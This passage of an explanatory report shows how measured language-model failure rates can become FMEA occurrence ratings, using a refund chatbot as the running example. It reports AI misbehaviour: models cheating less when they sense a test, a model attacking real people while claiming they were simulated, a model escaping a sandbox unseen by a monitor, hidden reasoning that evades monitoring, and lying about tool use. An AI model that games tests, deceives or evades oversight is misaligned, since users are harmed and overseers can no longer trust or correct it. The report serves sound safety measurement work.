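OpenAI's later replay for GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse, with the simulated session passing as real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the resulting rates as evidence about risk inside the company and not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere, because its staff and customers use the model differently.

### Public chats as a substitute

Most companies and outside researchers have no access to a large developer's logs. Sheahan and Carroll instead used 2023 and 2024 chats from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of the ChatGPT models of that time.

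For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but a team choosing between two models this way would still often pick the wrong one.

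Some estimates were much further off than the averages suggest. In the companion analysis, which added o3 and GPT-5, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Their mean error for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, was 3.6, so the two figures can't be the same kind of average, and a few extreme misses probably account for much of the larger one.

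WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Still, the replays reproduced GPT-5.1's habit of using the browser as a calculator, at a rate similar to the one in deployment. No model had that habit when people wrote those prompts, so old conversations can expose some new failures.

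Grading without the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, raised the average error only slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled, presumably because graders can't easily detect uncertainty from a confident answer alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Their ranking of the models matched that of Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, on 53 of 55 pairs. The ranking is weak evidence of actual failure rates, because the researchers had no production data from the other companies to compare it with. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

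All of this checking used ChatGPT traffic. WildChat is a reasonable substitute for a general chatbot's traffic, but the refund company would learn almost nothing from it about how often a model invents refund rules. The company could learn more from a few hundred old emails from its own customers.

### When the model can tell that it's a test

Evaluation awareness can also stop a test rate from carrying over to real use, if the model notices the test and behaves differently.

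Tests are usually easy to spot. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. These are the results, along with how often the model's original reasoning mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment:

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Awareness mentioned in the reasoning |
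|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Maths, coding and question-answering tests | 98.9–100% | 0% |

Most of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the detector mislabelled as tests often came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did, which is one of the best arguments for the method.

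The second column of figures shows that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, which draws on British government testing of Claude Opus 4.6, reports a similar gap. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the reasoning for words like "test" therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

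A model that recognises a test distorts the measured rate only if it then behaves differently. Models may behave better when they think somebody is watching, which would make test rates too low. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found such an effect in a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

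In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

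The two findings may not conflict, since the models and tasks differed, and peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. But together they show that a team can't apply a standard correction when a model recognises a test, because the measured rate could be too low or too high.

Developers don't always publish enough to judge how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Anthropic had an investigator model with access to Claude's internal workings review transcripts of Claude's audits. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.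 Without that estimate, readers don't know whether to adjust Anthropic's failure rates up or down.

A model's belief that a situation is fake can also be wrong. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A team that discards every such run will underestimate the rate of bad behaviour.

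### Newer models are harder to measure

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The details appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings:

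- In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Considering the possibility isn't the same as concluding that it's true.
- Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.
- The institute asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 made an attempt, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

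The last figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a version of the model without its safeguards and had told it to try, so this isn't a rate of spontaneous misbehaviour.

These results matter for failure rates because many graders depend on what a model writes down. For example, if a newer model does more of its thinking without writing it out, the measured rate of fabricated facts will fall even if users receive just as many false claims. OpenAI found that merely telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor that read its reasoning could make the model write out much less of that reasoning.

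A grader's sensitivity, like a failure rate, may not carry over to the next model. This is less of a problem for invented refund rules, because a grader can check the reply against the refund page without seeing the model's reasoning.

### Which rates carry over

The evidence is strongest for applying a rate from one version of a model to the next in the same product, with the same kind of users. The old rate is a good starting point, and for GPT-5.4 it was typically off by a factor of about 1.5 and at worst by about five. It also helps to replay recent conversations with the new version, which can reveal a large change that the old rate can't. If the two estimates differ by a lot, the team should watch that failure closely after the switch and be ready to return to the old version.

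A team can also reweight a rate for a product with a different mix of prompts if the model, instructions and software stay the same and the prompt categories are narrow. The arithmetic is sound, but none of the studies above tested it on two real products, so the team should replace the estimate with a rate measured from the new product's first few weeks of logs.

Public chats can provide a rough estimate of how common an ordinary chat failure will be in a general assistant. Estimates from these chats aren't accurate enough for agents or specialised products.

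The case for using a rate from another company's product is much weaker, even if that product runs the same model. If the refund company used ChatGPT's rate for fabricated facts, the prompts, instructions, documents and software would all differ, and the category wouldn't match its worksheet row. The company would get a better estimate by replaying a few thousand of its own chats or, before launch, by testing on old customer emails.

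## How is a measured rate turned into an occurrence rating?

The simplest method is to look up the rate in a table. *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, the car industry reference card, uses this one:

| Rank | Failures per thousand vehicles or items |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 or more |
| 9 | 50 |
| 8 | 20 |
| 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 or fewer |

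When a rating falls between two ranks, teams should use the higher one, according to Carlson's article for Accendo Reliability. The refund chatbot invents a rule in 0.3% of turns, or three per thousand. That lies between ranks 5 and 6, so the missing occurrence rating in its worksheet row is 6. With a severity of 6 and a detection rating of 8, the risk priority number is 288.

### One rate on four scales

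A different table could have given a different rank. Anderson (2001) reproduces two textbook scales, by Dieter and by McDermott, in a teaching sheet. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) uses another, which groups the ranks into bands. These are the ranks for five failure rates, rounded up where necessary:

| Failure rate | Car industry card | Dieter | McDermott | 2021 scale |
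|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9–10 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7–8 |
| 1 in 310 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5–6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2–4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2–4 |

The scales mostly give similar ratings for moderate rates but not for rare ones. A failure that happens once in 10,000 turns gets a 2 on the card and a 5 on McDermott's scale. In the refund row, the risk priority number would be 96 with the card's rating and 240 with McDermott's.

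The car industry has changed its own scale too. Carlson's worked examples follow the industry's 2008 manual, where a steering pump that fails at a rate of 1 in 2,000 gets a 5 and a factory process that fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 gets a 3. On the older card, these rates would get a 3 and a 1.

Anderson's sheet also has a column that ranks failures by how often they happen over time, from one in more than five years (rank 1) to one a day (rank 10). This column is unsuitable for a busy chatbot. At a million turns a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns happens ten times a day, so it would get a 10 by time but a 1 on the card.

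### Turn, conversation or user?

The card counts vehicles, but a chatbot team has to decide what to count, and that can matter more than the choice of scale. In March 2026, OpenAI's grader found fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns in ChatGPT's production logs. If failures are independent, the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ gives the share of longer units with at least one failure:

| Unit | Share with at least one failure | Rank | Ranks possible if failures aren't independent |
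|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.32% | 6 | 6 |
| Conversation of ten turns | 3.2% | 9 | 6–9 |
| 1,000 turns by one user | 96% | 10 | 6–10 |

A conversation of 16 turns is already long enough for a 10.

Independence is a strong assumption, since failures often cluster. The last column uses the limits $p \le P \le np$, which hold whether or not failures are independent. A team with its own logs doesn't need the assumption, because it can count the conversations that contain a failure.

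A user's 1,000 turns are the closest match to a vehicle's design life, but rating occurrence per user gives nearly every failure a 10, which doesn't help a team decide what to fix first. If failures are independent, any failure more common than about 5 in 100,000 turns would affect more than 5% of users over 1,000 turns and so get a 10. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, 17 are that common.

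The rate per turn is usually better for ranking the rows of a worksheet, since it still separates common failures from rare ones. It also works for comparing two versions of a model, as long as their replies are about equally long.

Other decisions need other units. To find out how often customers leave a chat with a false belief about refunds, the company should count conversations, because one wrong reply is enough to mislead a customer. To decide whether to warn regular users about a risk, it should count users over a year. If a single failure would be a disaster, it should estimate the number expected across the whole deployment by multiplying the rate per turn by the number of turns. At one failure per 10 million turns, a service with a million turns a day should expect about 37 failures a year, even though the rate per turn gets the lowest possible rank.

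The team should use the same unit in every row, whichever unit it chooses. Otherwise a row that counts users will outrank a row that counts turns, even if the failure in the first row is much rarer.

### Rating the design instead of the rate

The car industry's main handbook, written jointly by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the US and its German counterpart, the VDA, has rated occurrence without a failure rate since 2019. A reader had asked Carlson whether an occurrence rating of 5 meant that 300 of 600,000 parts made in a year would fail. He replied that the rates in occurrence tables were only guidelines, that the ratings are subjective, and that future standards would leave the rates out to prevent this misreading.

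The new table asks how much experience the team has with the design, and how well its prevention controls work. Omnex's *AIAG VDA DFMEA for Practitioners* (2019), a training course, reproduces the version for product designs. These are some of the ratings, in shortened form:

| Rating | Experience with the design | Standards and prevention controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First use of a new technology anywhere | No standards; controls can't predict performance or don't exist |
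| 8 | First use of an innovation in a new application | Few standards, none directly applicable |
| 6 | Similar to earlier designs, with some testing or field experience | Standards exist but can't ensure that the cause won't occur |
| 4 | Almost identical to an earlier design, with short field experience | Controls indicate that the design is likely to conform |
| 2 | Almost identical to a mature design, with long field experience | Controls give confidence that the design conforms |
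| 1 | (None needed) | The design makes the cause impossible |

Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020) defends this approach on the grounds that teams without good data often have to guess the probabilities. It also argues that qualitative ratings needn't be purely subjective. In the handbook's table for manufacturing processes, for example, controls that rely on people following rules can't get an occurrence rating below 2, however good they are.

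By analogy, telling a chatbot never to invent a refund rule shouldn't earn an occurrence rating of 1 either, because it relies on the model to comply. Having ordinary software copy the rule from a database might earn a 1, at least for the cause it removes.

The new table automatically raises the rating for an unfamiliar application, which is useful for language models because a rate measured on one product often doesn't hold in another. But two chatbots with equally long histories and similar controls could get the same rating even if one fails a hundred times as often. A team with 10,000 graded conversations has better evidence than the table requires.

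Measurements can still affect the rating. The first edition included a note that ratings of 7 to 10 could drop after product validation. AIAG (2020), a list of corrections, extended this to all ratings but also removed an alternative table for time-based failure predictions. Companies can keep using their older worksheets, according to Omnex's *Introduction to AIAG VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), so an engineer may see either kind of rating.

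### With or without the safeguards?

A measured rate depends on which safeguards were running, so the team has to decide which ones to include. Carlson counts prevention controls towards the occurrence rating, and Omnex does the same if the controls are part of the intended design. The refund chatbot's rate should therefore come from tests with its real instructions and documents in place.

A filter that checks replies before customers see them is harder to classify, because it prevents harm by detecting failures. Suppose the model invents a rule in 0.3% of turns and a filter blocks 90% of those replies. The team can enter a 6 for the model's rate and account for the filter in the detection rating. Or it can enter a 3 for the 0.03% that reach customers, and rate detection by how likely staff are to catch those. If it enters a 3 and also improves the detection rating because of the filter,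 it counts the same safeguard twice.

The first option is usually better because it shows how much depends on the filter. If the filter breaks, or another team reuses the model without it, customers will see ten times as many invented rules. The team should also check whether a published rate was measured with safeguards in place.

### Should anyone estimate the probability?

Some safety standards do not rely on an estimate of how often software fails. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, required makers to assume a 100% probability for any software failure that could lead to a hazard. A 2015 amendment kept this assumption but allowed makers to consider safeguards outside the software when deciding how strict their development process must be. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, sorts software into control categories according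 to how much it can do without a person or another system intervening. The category and the severity of the possible mishap together determine how rigorously the developer must analyse and test the software.

Assuming the worst makes sense for ordinary software because nobody knows how often users will trigger a hidden bug. It also stops a developer from dismissing a dangerous fault with an invented probability.

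The main argument for estimating anyway is that a language model fails often enough for a team to count the failures in a sample of its outputs. Gumaan defines separate risks for output that contradicts its source and output that adds something unsupported, and each could have its own worksheet row. If the team instead assumed every failure was certain, every row would get a 10, and the occurrence column would be useless for deciding what to fix first.

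This argument works only when the team knows roughly what inputs to expect. It is weak for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose inputs that cause failures and change them when a defence works. It also fails for disasters too rare to test for. The sensible compromise is to measure ordinary failures, but assume that a catastrophic one will eventually happen and design the product to limit the damage. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects methods for doing this without probabilities, such as dividing a system into compartments so that damage can't spread, or adding a device that shuts it down quickly. The list also includes FMEA, which can uncover failures even if nobody fills in the occurrence column.

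ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, offers a more detailed way to think about probability. It allows makers to split the probability of harm into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and $P_2$ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Suppose 0.3% of the refund chatbot's turns contain an invented rule, and 5% of those lead a customer to lose money. The probability of harm is then 0.015% per turn, which gets a 3 on the card instead of the 6 that the 0.3% failure rate gets. Carlson's definition of occurrence covers the failure and its cause but not what the customer does next, so the worksheet should use the 6.

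The split is useful because the company needs different evidence for each part. It can measure $P_1$ by grading chats, but to estimate $P_2$ it has to find out what customers did afterwards.

*Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework* tried to estimate both parts for chatbots talking to people who may be suicidal. It tested 14 open models on tasks such as recognising suicidal thoughts in synthetic conversations, which psychiatrists had checked. It estimated the probabilities partly from the share of cases each model missed. $P_1$ ranged from 2 in 100 million to 2.6 in 10,000, and $P_2$ from about 7 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

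The highest $P_1$ is 13,000 times the lowest, so one model's estimate is of little use for predicting another's. The evidence for $P_2$ is weaker than for $P_1$, because a synthetic conversation has no real person whom a bad reply could harm. The researchers present the method as a way to identify where real-world evidence is needed.

Makers of medical AI in Great Britain typically show that they comply with the law by following standards such as ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, according to the *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator. They have less guidance for language models than for other AI, because an official guide to using ISO 14971 for machine learning excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, as BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971* notes.

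### Why multiplying the ranks is disputed

Bowles criticised the risk priority number in a 2003 paper, which a journal reprinted as *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). It lists four problems, which the figures above help to illustrate:

- **Ranks aren't quantities.** On the card, an 8 stands for 20 times the failure rate of a 4, not twice the rate. Moving from 1 to 2 multiplies the rate by ten, while moving from 6 to 7 only doubles it.
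- **The scale has gaps.** Risk priority numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900.
- **Very different failures get the same number.** Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives the example of a life-threatening failure with ratings of 10, 6 and 2, and a barely noticeable one with 2, 6 and 10. Both come to 120.
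- **Small changes can have large effects.** One extra occurrence rank adds 48 to the refund row's number, but only 4 if severity and detection are both 2.

Quality Digest explains that multiplication makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which is why 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. A failure rate has a true zero, but converting it to a rank preserves only the order, so the result can't be meaningfully multiplied.

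A team can avoid this by multiplying the original quantities. If 0.3% of turns contain an invented rule, 5% of those cost somebody money, and the average loss is $650, the expected loss is about $98 per 1,000 turns. The method works well for refunds but badly for injuries, which are hard to price.

Ratings are often rough guesses as well. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a medical AI system and warns that subjective ratings make the risk priority number quite uncertain. If each of the refund row's three ratings could be off by one in either direction, their product could range from 175 to 441.

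The 2019 handbook replaced the risk priority number with an action priority (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). Instead of multiplying its three ratings, the team looks them up in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. A high priority means the team must either improve its controls or explain in writing why they are adequate. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another car industry standard, has also introduced the action priority, although Barsalou notes that its users can still choose the older method.

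For a detection rating of 8, as in the refund row, the table gives these priorities:

| Severity | Occurrence 1 | Occurrence 2–3 | Occurrence 4–7 | Occurrence 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Low | High | High | High |
| 4–6 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The refund row has a severity rating of 6 and an occurrence rating of 6, which together give it a medium priority. If the company measured the rate per ten-turn conversation instead of per turn, the occurrence rating could rise to 9 and the priority to high.

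In the top row, which matters most for safety, failures are severe and hard to detect, and only an occurrence rating of 1 avoids a high priority. In the handbook, a 1 means that the design makes the cause impossible, which no number of successful tests can show. The team therefore gains little from measuring the failure rate precisely and should work on the design or detection instead.

Action priority doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings and found that acting on high and medium priorities required about as many actions as acting on every combination with a risk priority number of 100 or more. Acting only on high priorities required fewer. Real worksheets may contain a different mix of ratings.

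The priorities are also based on the handbook's own rating tables. Omnex advises companies that change those tables to review the priority table too, and the same advice applies to anyone who combines the priority table with ranks from the older card.

### What to enter when the rate is uncertain

A single rank can hide a lot of uncertainty. If the refund company sees no failures in 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, which is rank 7. But the true rate could be below 1 in 100,000, which is rank 1.

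Larger tests narrow the range of plausible ranks, though sometimes less than expected. Apollo's 17 failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with rates from 0.10% to 0.27%, or ranks 4 to 6. The sample behind GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts was so large that chance alone wouldn't move the rate out of rank 6. Grader errors could, but only if more than 38% of the flagged replies were false alarms or the grader missed more than 36% of the real failures.

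One option is to rate the upper bound. This is cautious and gives the team a reason to test more, because 3,000 clean runs would lower the rank from 7 to 4 and 30,000 would lower it to 2. But the rank then partly measures how much testing the team has done. A harmless row with 30 clean runs would get a 10, while a row with 30 real failures in 10,000 runs would get a 6.

A reader asked Carlson whether a team should base its rating on a 1% failure rate if tests show with 95% confidence that 99% of items will pass, a case much like the 300 clean runs. He said that a team can use test results if it has them, but that design FMEAs often take place too early for that. This timing problem doesn't apply to a company that can test its chatbot before launch.

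*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* is similarly cautious in scoring the risks of medical chatbots. Published hallucination rates ranged from about 1% for tightly constrained note-taking to more than 60% for open-ended clinical cases. Where studies disagreed like this, the paper based its score on the higher-risk setting. It scored hallucination 8 out of 10 for patients and 7 for clinicians, but these scores combine prevalence with severity, so they aren't occurrence ratings. Using the higher-risk setting makes sense for a general warning, but it would overstate the risk for a hospital that uses a model only for note-taking.

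The team can also enter a range. The refund company's 300 clean runs would give "1–7". A range can't produce a single risk priority number, but it works well with the priority table. At a severity of 6 and a detection rating of 8, occurrence ratings from 1 to 7 give a low or medium priority, so the test has ruled out a high one. To be confident that the priority is low, the team would need an upper bound of 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 clean runs. It can then decide whether that much testing costs less than improving the chatbot.

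The team should choose which type of bound to use before it looks at the results. With no failures in 300 runs, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.2%, which corresponds to rank 8 and a high priority.

The team could also replace the scale with one in powers of ten. For a failure rate $F$, the rank could be

$$O = 10 + \lceil \log_{10} F \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and 1 is the lowest rank allowed. A failure that always happens gets a 10, a rate of 1 in 10 gets a 9, and 1 in a billion gets a 1. GPT-5.4's fabricated facts would get an 8 per turn, a 9 per ten-turn conversation and a 10 per 1,000 turns, so the choice of unit would matter less than it does on the card.

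This scale also separates failure rates that the card groups together at both ends. The card gives a 1 to every rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower, and a 10 to both 6% and 13%. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, recommends setting occurrence partly from validation data, so that an accuracy of 94% means a failure rate of about 6%. He also describes a model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 87% over six months without triggering an alert. Its failure rate more than doubles, from 6% to 13%, and its rank on the new scale rises from 9 to 10.

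A drawback of the new scale is that its middle ranks are coarser. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns. This increase raises the rank from 4 to 6 on the card but only from 7 to 8 on the new scale. The company also couldn't compare the new ranks with those in its other worksheets and would have to rebuild the priority table.

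A company that already uses FMEA would probably do best to keep its existing scale, rate the upper bound for severe failures, and use a range for the rest. A new scale is worthwhile only if most of the worksheet concerns language models. Either way, the measured rate should stay on the worksheet beside the rank. If the refund company found 30 invented rules in 10,000 logged turns, the entry could be "6 (0.3% of turns, 95% interval 0.20–0.43%, from production logs, reply filter not counted)". Someone who uses another scale or unit can then work out a new rank without repeating the test.
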